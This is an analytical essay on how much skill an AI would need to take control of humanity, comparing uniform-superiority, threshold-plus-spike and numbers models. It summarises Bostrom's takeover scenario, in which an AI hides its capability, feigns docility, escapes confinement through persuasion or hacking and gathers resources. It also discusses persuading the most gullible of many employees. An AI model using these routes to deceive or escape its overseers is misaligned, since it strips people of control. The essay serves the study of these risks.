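# Does taking control require superhuman skill, or adequate skill everywhere and one strong advantage?

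## What is the disagreement about?

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain lasting power over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* raised this worry in 1872, though its machines never take control, and Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he wrote about the subject, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that would all have to be met: capabilities sufficient to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The dispute over skill is about the first condition, specifically how capable an AI would have to be, and at what.

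For a long time, people approached this by asking how fast an AI would improve. In a "hard takeoff", an AI improves so fast, and so far past human intelligence, that nobody can control it any more. In a soft takeoff, it improves slowly enough for people to react. Kaj Sotala called that choice too narrow in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016). He thought it was more useful to ask which competencies an AI has to master, and how well compared with humans, before it can dominate the world.

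The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no consensus on which combinations of capability levels would be enough for an AI to take control. The 2026 edition reports that experts still disagree about which combination of capabilities is needed and at what level.

### Control, catastrophe and extinction

The confusion comes partly from people arguing about different outcomes. Taking control, or takeover, means gaining lasting power over humanity's future against human wishes. It doesn't have to kill anyone. Takeover would include a future described in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), in which people stay numerous and even prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over where civilization is going.

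Policy documents more often use the phrase "loss of control", which is broader than "takeover". A system that escapes its operators and keeps running on stolen servers is out of control, but it need not control anything else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence (intelligence that greatly exceeds that of humans). In a takeover, humanity as a whole loses control at the highest level.

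The debate's main technical term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI could have such an advantage without acting on it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might achieve very little today.

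Causing a catastrophe takes less than taking control. Sotala proposed a second term, "major strategic advantage", for advantages that are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society without dominating it. An AI that wrecked civilization and was destroyed along with it would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill ten million people or more and seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Sotala adds that someone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war without superhuman intelligence.

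Extinction is different again, and should not be treated as simply the next step up from control. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in Scientific American that his team thought an AI would have to meet four requirements to wipe out humankind, and would fail if it missed any of them. It would have to acquire extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and keep itself going once no humans were left to support it.

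An AI that rules over people rather than killing them can leave them to run the power stations, so it may never need the ability to survive alone. But it has to hold its position against every later challenge, which a purely destructive attacker does not. For this reason, the EA Forum entry suggests that domination may be much harder than destruction. Sotala makes the related point that an AI that values the people now alive has to avoid the most destructive methods, and that gentler ones may require more sophisticated abilities. How capable the AI must be therefore depends on what it is trying to bring about.

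### Three models of the skill required

A system's capability profile is its level of skill at each kind of task. Current arguments about takeover assume three different kinds of profile.

In the uniform-superiority model, an AI greatly exceeds humans in every relevant skill. Sotala thinks earlier writers concentrated on hard takeoff because if an AI is vastly better than humans at everything, one can assume that some attack will beat the defences and need not ask which. Readers often associate this model with Bostrom and his list of strategic "superpowers".

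The threshold-plus-spike model requires much less of the AI. It must have adequate competence, meaning enough skill at each needed task that the plan does not fail there, given the opposition it meets. It must also have at least one spike, a skill far above both its other skills and those of its human opponents, and high enough to overcome human defences. Sotala's account of "crucial capabilities" is the most fully developed version of this model.

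On the numbers model, many coordinated AIs of roughly human skill can take control without a spike, because together they come to rival humanity in population and resources. Holden Karnofsky made this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes.

A little notation makes the differences exact. Let c_i be the AI's level in skill i, h_i the human level in the same skill, and m_i the minimum the plan needs. Let s_k be the level at which skill k overcomes human defences. Then the three conditions are:

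- Uniform superiority: c_i is far above h_i for every relevant skill i.
- Threshold-plus-spike: c_i ≥ m_i for every needed skill i, and c_k ≥ s_k for at least one skill k.
- Numbers: c_i ≥ m_i for every needed skill i, and very many copies act in coordination.

Only the first condition mentions the human level directly. The other two measure the AI against the plan and the defences, which can change, so a level of skill that is adequate at one time might be far from adequate at another. The 2025 safety report notes that if oversight and safeguards improve, the minimum capabilities needed to undermine control (m_i and s_k in this notation) rise too. These thresholds can also fall, for instance when a company gives an AI permissions it would otherwise have had to steal.

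The symbols are shorthand for quantities that nobody has a scale to measure. Sienicki and Sienicki say the same of their own comparison between AI capability and human control. Neither has an agreed measure, they say, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful number. The notation also treats skills as separate when they may not be. The 2025 report gives AI development as an example of a capability that can enable others, so a system whose only strength is improving AI may have quite different strengths some months later.

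### Enough, or required?

Each of the three conditions can be read as sufficient, meaning it is enough for the outcome, or as necessary, meaning the outcome cannot happen without it. Uniform superiority may well be enough for taking control without being required for it, and Sotala makes the same point about hard takeoff.

Many bad arguments confuse necessary conditions for taking control with sufficient ones. Suppose a critic says that intelligence has many dimensions and that no AI will lead in all of them. This is strongly reassuring if taking control requires superiority in every dimension, but if such superiority is merely sufficient, the critic has ruled out only one route. Sotala replies that an AI needs to be superintelligent only in the dimensions that matter for the outcome. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he describes several routes to a decisive advantage, including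 a gradual handover of work and responsibility to machines, and argues that each could be sufficient by itself.

Showing that a system need not be superior everywhere does not show that some weaker set of abilities is enough. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a system could occupy a consequential role without beating humans in every domain, but deny that this demonstrates anything about whether current or moderately capable systems could bring about an existential outcome. To establish that such systems could, they want a credible pathway to a specified permanent result that accounts for safeguards and people's chances to recover.

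The three models could all be true if each is read as a claim about what is enough to take control. The disagreement is about how weak a condition can be and still be enough.

### One invented AI

An imaginary plan needs five skills: breaking into computer systems, long-range planning, persuasion, managing money, and running factories. Each skill has a score from 0 to 10, and a skilled human scores 5. The plan needs a score of at least 4 in every skill. A score of 8 in breaking into computer systems is enough to defeat human computer security, and "far above human" also begins at 8. All these numbers are made up.

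The AI scores 9 at breaking into systems, 5 at planning, persuasion and money, and 1 at running factories. Only one copy of it exists. The first row of the table describes this AI, and the other rows describe variations of it.

| The AI | Scores | Copies | Uniform superiority | Threshold-plus-spike | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9, 5, 5, 5, 1 | One | Not met | Not met | Not met |
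| With passable factory skills | 9, 5, 5, 5, 4 | One | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Passable at everything, mass-produced | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 | Hundreds of millions | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Excellent at everything | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | One | Met | Met | Not met |

The original AI fails all three conditions, but for different reasons. It falls short of uniform superiority in four of its five skills, the three passable ones as well as the hopeless one. Under the threshold-plus-spike standard, its only defect is factory management, and raising that score from 1 to 4, which is still below a skilled human, would be enough to meet the standard. Under the numbers model, its excellent hacking gives it no extra advantage. It lacks copies, and copying it as it stands would produce many systems that cannot run a factory.

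"Not met" does not mean "safe". The lone AI in the last row excels at everything but does not meet the numbers condition, and anyone who holds the numbers model would still say it might take control by another route.

An AI may also be able to get others to do what it does badly. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay about which AI milestones matter, gives the example of an AI that is bad at physically solving Rubik's cubes but can pay or persuade humans to solve them. If our AI can hire people to run its factories, it no longer needs that skill itself, and its score of 1 doesn't matter. The plan then relies more on persuasion and money, so m_i presumably rises for those, and a score of 5 may no longer be enough. The AI would also depend on human labour, so hiring people might work for an AI that wants control but not for one whose plan ends in extinction.

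### What depends on the answer

The first issue is how early danger could begin. If taking control requires uniform superiority, danger can't begin until every needed skill is far above the human level. If threshold-plus-spike is enough, it could begin once every needed skill is adequate and one skill has overtaken the defences against it. On the numbers model, it could begin once every needed skill is adequate and there is enough computing power to run the copies.

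Adequate skill can be well below "far above human", so the second and third dates could come years before the first. All three could also come at almost the same time if the weakest skills improve last and then very quickly. According to the abstract of Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and full superintelligence. Sotala worried that people watching for superintelligence would miss a "dumb" general AI that had the few skills a takeover needs and little else.

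The second point of disagreement is what evaluators, the people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, should measure. Someone who believes that taking control requires superiority everywhere can follow broad measures of general ability and worry when the weak spots disappear. Someone who takes the threshold-plus-spike model seriously has to track both the system's strongest offensive skill, relative to current defences, and the weakest of the skills its plan requires. Under the numbers model, much of the evidence concerns what a copy costs to run, how many copies exist, and whether they can coordinate unnoticed, rather than skill in the ordinary sense.

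*Not all capabilities will be created equal* proposes watching another capability, skill at real-world strategic action, meaning predicting people and groups, building coalitions, and planning over years. Its author expects no existential risk from AI before agents reach human level at this, and expects the risk to follow soon afterwards. One commenter doubted that it would follow so soon, since humans would by then have other AI systems helping them and human-level skill would no longer be enough.

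Existing tests mostly assess properties one at a time. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and graded the evidence for eight properties, including persuasion, strategic deception and autonomous replication. Some of the eight, such as self-preservation, are tendencies more than skills. The researchers judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. They did not model how the properties work together, but all three conditions concern combinations of properties. An evaluator cannot tell from separate grades for persuasion and replication whether any single system clears every threshold at once.

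## Superhuman compared with whom?

Calling an AI superhuman requires a value for the human level, h_i, which depends on the humans chosen for comparison. Arguments about takeover use at least four points of comparison: a typical person, the best individual, an organised team of experts, and civilization as a whole, with its tools and institutions. An AI can be far better than a typical person at a skill while still being far worse at it than civilization.

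Writers disagree about how far apart a typical person and the best individual are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds. If he is right, an AI might pass from one level to the other very quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* offers evidence that the human range is substantial compared with the range of intelligence below it, which would give people more time to notice an AI crossing it.

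A team can outperform every individual in it. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles gives the example of SpaceX, which designs better rockets than any single engineer could. One employee knows engines and another knows aerodynamics, so the company's expertise is broader than any one person's, though not necessarily deeper in either specialty. Civilization contains all such teams, along with courts, armies, markets and now many AI systems.

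Cost also matters. OpenAI's o3, which later systems have overtaken, scored 87.5% on a set of 100 puzzles on which the average crowd worker got about 64%. But *Superhuman isn't well specified*, an essay on the word's ambiguity, points out that o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, while a human could solve one for about $5. Even if a performance that expensive is superhuman in a demonstration, it may be useless in a plan that needs it thousands of times a day.

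### Where the usual definitions fall

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a well-known scale in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They graded AI systems against adults who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing includes only fluent, literate adults. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. "Superhuman" means outperforming all humans. The researchers rated AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman because it beat the world's leading scientists at that one task.

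A general system's grade on this scale is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent system can be superhuman at some of them. Morris and colleagues nonetheless expected worries about existential risk to arise mostly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. The scale's percentiles compare a system with individual people, so a system at the top outperforms each person separately, and there is no further level for outperforming a laboratory or an army. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later Google framework, describes the levels as a first step and adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that a general AI should match.

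Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, which leaves open whose performance he means. His three forms of it, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises, suggest different answers:

- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. The obvious comparison is with one person working to the same deadline.
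- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best at work that splits into parallel parts. The comparison is with organisations. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than current human groups, so today's corporations fall short.
- Quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. Adding more people to the other side would not help much.

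Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they can ultimately achieve. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, notes that he sets the threshold for his strategic "superpowers" at the combined capability of the rest of civilization.

Yudkowsky uses a stricter standard than winning. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines an agent as "efficient" relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. You can't tell beforehand that its estimates will be too high, or think of a strategy that would serve its goals better than the one it picks. The model is a heavily traded stock market, where share prices are often wrong, but someone who claims to reliably predict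 10% monthly moves in large American companies is almost certainly mistaken.

An AI can be superhuman without being efficient. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* describes a game-playing program that shocks human masters with its strength but sometimes plays moves they can see are wrong. This matters for a takeover because opponents who can predict an AI's mistake can prepare for it, even if the AI beats them nearly every time.

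Like uniform superiority, efficiency may be sufficient but not necessary for a dangerous outcome. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI that is efficient relative to civilization can use any tactic a human can think of, but a weaker AI might use many of those tactics too.

### The best of a thousand, a million and eight billion

How good is the best person in a group? Suppose that a skill follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and pick N people at random. The expected skill of the best of them is

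E(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of people below x. The factor N is there because any of the N people might be the best, and the last factor is the chance that all the others fall below. The results grow slowly:

| People | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Total output if their work simply adds up |
|---|---|---|
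| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,000 times one average person |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 1 million times |
| 8 billion | 6.41 | 8 billion times |

An AI five standard deviations above the human mean would narrowly beat the expected best of a million people, but about 2,300 living people would still be better than it. At seven standard deviations, there would be only about a 1% chance that anyone alive was better.

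That comparison suits problems where the single best idea decides the outcome and everyone else can then use it, such as finding a proof or a software flaw. It is a bad guide to work like guarding ten thousand buildings or running a power grid, where the last column matters more. One brilliant AI can do little of that work unless it can run many copies or work extremely fast.

The figures also shouldn't pass for measurements of human talent. Nobody knows whether real skills follow a bell curve six standard deviations out.

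Miles applies the same idea to suggestions. He simulates a team in which everyone proposes a strategy and the team keeps the best one. An individual's ideas average 100 on his scale, and the best from a thousand people averages only about 135. (He gives the standard deviation as 20, but his results fit a value of about 11. At 20, a thousand people would reach about 165.)

As he notes, even this overestimates real teams, because their members have read the same books and make the same mistakes. If the quality of any two people's suggestions has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of a thousand drops from 3.24 standard deviations to about 2.3. The team also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that did much to win the game. A commentator took it for a mistake, and a committee of Go players would probably have voted it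 down.

Some work can't be divided. A corporation can do far more work per day than one person, but it can't react faster than the slowest person who has to approve its response.

### One player against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game against "the World" on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people took part. A panel of strong young players suggested moves, and the crowd chose each one by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months. Miles considers the game the classic example of people failing to combine their intelligence into something well above the human level.

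Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, did less well in 2025 against more than 143,000 people on Chess.com, who also chose their moves by vote. Each side had 24 hours per move. They played freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns so that memorised openings are of little use. The crowd forced a draw by repeating the position three times.

The average voter in either game would have lost quickly to the champion, so pooling raised the level of play. But neither crowd beat its opponent. A plurality vote picks the most popular move, so a brilliant move wins only if enough voters see why it is brilliant. Two games played under different rules cannot establish much more than that. Chess also prevents a crowd from using its numbers, since 143,000 people still get one move at a time, whereas a police force facing an AI could act in many places at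 once.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Persuasion has been tested on a much larger scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

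| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000, so they had good reason to try. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They trailed the AI in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

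The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like a speed advantage than a quality one.

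The experiment also leaves open how an organised team would have done. The experimenters disabled copying and pasting, and the humans couldn't type while waiting for a reply. According to the paper, these restrictions may have slowed them down compared with settings where people can paste in prepared answers. A debater with a research staff and a file of ready-made arguments might have closed some of the gap.

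In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

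### Persuading a person and persuading an institution

These experiments are good evidence that AI can out-persuade individual experts in text, but weak evidence about whether it can sway institutions, because the participants made up their minds alone, after hearing one side, with at most £1 at stake. Moving someone's opinion on a policy by 13 points doesn't show that an AI could get a bank officer to release funds against the rules.

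An institution can phone to confirm who is writing, ask a second person to check, wait a week, or have its own AI argue the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that authentication and verification may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets, and that its advantage over strangers may not extend to people the targets already know and trust.

Institutions also do much of their thinking in advance. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target. The employee who steps in is no quicker or cleverer than anyone else, but the company may have spent months working out the procedures and incentives that put somebody there. A persuasive AI would similarly have to get past rules that people wrote to prevent fraud.

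Still, an attacker can sometimes succeed by persuading one employee rather than the whole institution. By the same best-of-N calculation, the most gullible of 1,000 employees with access to something valuable is expected to be 3.24 standard deviations below average in resistance to persuasion. An AI that can talk to all of them at once can reach that person. Requiring two people to approve an action is a useful defence because it removes this advantage. If one employee in a thousand would give in, and the AI cannot choose the second approver, the chance that a random pair would both give in is about one in a million. The protection is weaker if the same false story would convince both.

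So the persuasion results matter most where one person can make the decision. It is hard to tell from these experiments whether the AI would win when several people have to agree and have time to check.

### Which humans would the AI face?

An AI with the persuasive ability that Hackenburg and colleagues measured is superhuman compared with a typical person and with every individual they tested. It might also be superhuman by the standard of Morris and colleagues, though the best salespeople and negotiators did not take part in the tests. Nobody has compared this ability with that of an organised team. The results give no reason to think it exceeds the combined persuasive ability of civilization, including its newspapers, churches, political parties and rival AI systems.

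If this AI tried to take power, it would not face all of those groups at once. To escape oversight, it would have to get past the people who run it and their monitoring tools. Arbital's scale from "infrahuman" to "optimal" fits this stage well because Arbital defines the levels relative to an AI's own programmers or operators, not to humanity in general. The worry that humans will lose a direct contest begins at "par-human", where the AI wins some of the time.

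Outside, the AI would need money and computing power, and its opponents would be security teams at banks and cloud companies. Many of these teams are expert and have good tools, so beating the best individual might not be enough. But the AI could look for the worst-defended company, and if that company held enough of what the AI needs, the skill of the average team would matter little.

Civilization becomes the right comparison once people know what is happening and act together. Arbital suggests that a strongly superhuman AI might win even then, despite a great material disadvantage, just as a superhuman Go player can give the world's best human a head start and still win. Its most extreme example is an AI that starts with a protein synthesizer and 72 hours' lead and defeats the world's combined military forces. The Go analogy shows that skill can outweigh a handicap in a game with fixed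 rules and equal turns, but it doesn't show how large a handicap skill can overcome in a war.

An AI that understood this would try to delay or avoid a contest with civilization as a whole. Civilization's combined capability is an obstacle only to the extent that people notice the danger and coordinate, and an AI that stays hidden long enough may have acquired many more resources by the time they do.

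## Did Bostrom's takeover argument require superiority in everything?

The usual source for the uniform-superiority model is chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI takes over the world after becoming far better than humans at every skill that matters. But the AI doesn't start with that superiority, and several of the steps it takes need much less skill than it has by then.

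Bostrom didn't think a single number could describe what an AI can do. He said that even if we knew a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could accomplish, because it might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that answer intelligence-test questions and do little else. So he listed six tasks that matter for gaining power, and said that a system that excels sufficiently at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

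| Superpower | What it would let an AI do | Whom the AI has to surpass |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raise its own intelligence | The rest of civilization combined |
| Strategizing | Achieve distant goals and overcome intelligent opposition | Strategic rivals |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into releasing it, sway states and organisations | The people it wants to influence |
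| Hacking | Steal computing power and money, escape confinement, hijack infrastructure and military robots | Computer security experts |
| Technology research | Create military forces, surveillance systems and automated space colonization | The rest of civilization combined |
| Economic productivity | Earn wealth to buy influence, services and hardware | The rest of civilization combined |

The summary in *Superintelligence 8* applies the "rest of civilization" standard to all six superpowers, but Bostrom's book explicitly applies it to only three. For the other three, an AI has to be highly skilled compared with the agents it is up against.

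Bostrom uses relative standards because an agent's power to shape the future depends partly on what agents with conflicting goals can do. He doesn't explain why he sets a higher standard for some superpowers, but one plausible reason is that research and production add up across people. To lead the world in technology, an AI has to compete with everyone's combined output, whereas to hack a system it has to beat only that system's defenders.

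The threshold for economic productivity is extremely high. According to an endnote in the book, a narrow AI earning its owners several billion dollars a year would still be four orders of magnitude short of the rest of the world economy. An AI that out-produced everyone else combined would already account for most of the economy, which seems more like the result of a takeover than a way to begin one. In the takeover scenario in the same chapter, the AI only needs to obtain enough money to buy computing power, data and services.

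### How one skill could supply the rest

Bostrom warned readers not to picture a superintelligence as a brilliant nerd with no social sense, though he thought the picture might fit an AI early in its development. His scenario starts with a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. It has to be easy to improve and good at AI design, and presumably also at mathematics and programming, but it may lack many talents that come naturally to people.

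It could get those talents later through what he calls indirect reach. An AI's direct reach covers what it can do now, and its indirect reach covers what it could do after using its present abilities to develop new ones. Suppose an AI scores 9 out of 10 at AI design and 1 at persuasion, and a plan needs at least 4 at persuasion. The AI would fail if it tried the plan today, but if it can first use its design skill to improve its own grasp of human psychology, the low score only delays the plan.

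An AI could also start with a superpower other than AI design. An AI with the strategizing superpower might arrange for human researchers to concentrate on improving it. Bostrom also thinks strategizing and social manipulation together could lead to the full set of superpowers.

Bostrom was unsure whether an AI could have some superpowers and lack the others for long. He could imagine a very large group of human-like minds that had the economic superpower but not the strategic one, or a specialised engineering AI with the technology superpower and no other skills. However, he thought the engineering AI might need a wide range of other abilities to understand what its users wanted, predict how a design would behave in use, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

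Social manipulation also depends on other knowledge. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out in his review *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that a master manipulator needs a good understanding of what people consider moral.

Bostrom thought that building a machine with any one superpower was probably "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building general human-level intelligence. If that's right, the first AI with a superpower would probably have at least passable ability in many other areas. Its abilities could still be very uneven, but it wouldn't be limited to one task the way a chess program is.

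### The four phases of the scenario

The scenario begins with a pre-criticality phase, in which scientists build the seed AI. Human programmers guide it and do most of the work, so at this stage it needs some skill at AI research, but less than they have.

The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI. Each improvement then also improves the system that makes the next one, so Bostrom expects the AI's ability to rise rapidly in an "intelligence explosion". At the start of this phase, the AI has to surpass only one team at one skill. It later acquires the intelligence amplification superpower, which means surpassing all of civilization at that skill, and uses it to develop the other five superpowers.

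In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI uses its strategizing superpower to make a plan, and may hide how capable it has become and act docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it can escape by persuading them to let it out or by hacking. It can gather computing power by spreading over the internet, or buy it with money from legal or illegal business. To act in the physical world, it can take over robots and automated laboratories, or persuade or pay people to help.

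Overt implementation starts once the AI no longer needs secrecy. The AI might begin by using a weapon it invented and secretly deployed during the previous phase to eliminate humans and any automatic systems that could oppose it. Bostrom also mentions routes that need no new weapon, such as hijacking political processes, manipulating financial markets or hacking into human-built weapons, though he thinks they may be unnecessarily slow. An AI sure that nobody could stop it might simply build over the land people live on, without attacking them.

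The AI that carries out the last two phases has all six superpowers, so it fits the uniform-superiority model. But the plan doesn't require all its abilities. The AI needs either persuasion or hacking to escape confinement, and any one of three ways to act physically. It could then win with a weapon or by other means.

The level of skill required also varies. The chapter's one detailed plan, a nanotechnology scenario borrowed from Yudkowsky, requires superhuman ability only in technology design, provided that the AI already has internet access. Bostrom says the other steps take no more than human intelligence. He notes that a human thought of the plan and that people already trick gullible internet users every day. The scenario therefore fits the view that taking control requires adequate skill everywhere and one strong advantage, although readers cite the chapter for the opposite view.

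Bostrom's argument doesn't require superiority in everything. His AI gains that superiority during the self-improvement phase, and he then asks what such an AI could do. He never tries to find the least capable AI that could succeed. He also assumes that the AI has no peers yet, which matters a great deal when the alternative is a world with several competing systems.

How much the argument shows therefore depends heavily on the self-improvement phase. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), another review of the book, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reason for doubting that phase. Hanson says that "intelligence" is just our name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He could see no plausible way for one project to increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world could. The review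 also cites Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on the book and found surprisingly little evidence that putting more effort into improving a technology, measured by funding, leads to much faster progress.

If Hanson is right, excelling at AI research would not quickly give an AI the other five superpowers. That makes the scenario as written less likely but doesn't rule out narrower routes. An AI that wanted control would have to seek it with whatever uneven skills it had, and Sotala's "crucial capabilities" address that situation.

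### Money and ordinary persuasion

A commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested easier ways to start an intelligence explosion. An AI with superhuman persuasion could get human AI researchers to work on it. Without that skill, roughly human-level persuasion and a lot of money would probably be enough, and the AI could get the money through economic productivity or hacking. The commenter thought basic human-level strategy would be enough for all of these.

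This is a modest set of skills. AI companies with plenty of money and ordinary powers of persuasion already hire researchers to improve their systems, so the combination gives an AI no obvious lead over them. To get ahead, it would have to spend more, hire better people, or have a better idea of what to work on.

Other participants argued about how much money and power an AI could gain by trading. One worried about a trading system that gathered trillions of dollars, enough to give its owners significant power and pay for research into more general AI. A second replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before it let one trader dominate them. A third said trading might earn billions, but the AI would have to buy and run companies to go further.

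Both replies are good objections to a plan that relies on trading alone. People can change the rules if an AI is visibly winning, and a fortune large enough to matter for world control requires skills other than trading. But the original suggestion needed only a smaller fortune, spent quietly on researchers and computers, and neither reply rules that out.

### A threshold that humanity passed long ago

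An argument in the same chapter seems to make the required level of skill very low. Bostrom defines a singleton as a political structure with enough internal coordination and no external opponents. A wise singleton is also patient and alert to existential risks. A set of capabilities exceeds the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" if a wise singleton with those capabilities could colonize and re-engineer a large part of the accessible universe when it faced no intelligent opposition or competition.

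Bostrom argues that humanity is already above this threshold. It can't colonize galaxies today, but if it were united and careful, it could eventually do so by going slowly. It could put off dangerous technologies such as synthetic biology and machine intelligence while it improved education and collective decision-making. Natural disasters that could end humanity are rare enough that the delay would be an acceptable risk. He even suggests that humans may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, with stone axes, bone tools and fire, though he admits that it's odd to say so when they had no chance of forming a singleton.

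The threshold is low because a singleton can make up for limited skill by taking more time. If it survives and keeps making progress, it will eventually reach its goal, since nobody will overtake it or shut it down first. An AI trying to take control from humans might be overtaken or shut down. Humanity has also been above the threshold for a long time, so an AI gains no advantage over humans just by exceeding it.

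A simple calculation shows how much opposition changes. Let A and W be the capabilities of the AI and of the rest of the world, as if each were a single quantity, and let them double every d_A and d_W years. If the AI starts behind but grows faster, it catches up after

T = log₂(W/A) ÷ (1/d_A − 1/d_W)

Suppose the world starts 100 times as capable as the AI. If the AI doubles its capability every year and the world doubles its own every two years, the AI draws level after about 13 years. If the world also doubles every year, the AI never catches up, although it is improving as fast as before. A singleton would reach any fixed level of capability even if it took a thousand years to double. The formula also favors the AI, because it assumes the AI grows undisturbed for 13 years, when people could be inspecting it, replacing it or building a rival.

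Competition is also the main reason Bostrom cares about how fast AI improves. He thinks a fast or medium takeoff would probably give one project a decisive strategic advantage, while a slow one would give others time to keep up.

The threshold is more relevant to what happens after a takeover. An AI that had already removed all opposition might need only modest abilities to go on developing. Even then, the very low estimates depend partly on people being around. According to Bostrom, a limited superintelligence could start building technology with just an ordinary screen, by using it to send instructions to a human accomplice.

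### Does more intelligence bring more power?

Davis made a more basic objection, that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In the book, Bostrom points to the human brain, which is only somewhat bigger and more complex than an ape's but made humans far more powerful. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a much simpler animal. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, where the animal with the far bigger brain still doesn't control the world.

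In remarks that Brundage quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly suggested that AI might hit a wall of rapidly growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent. He called this an informed guess.

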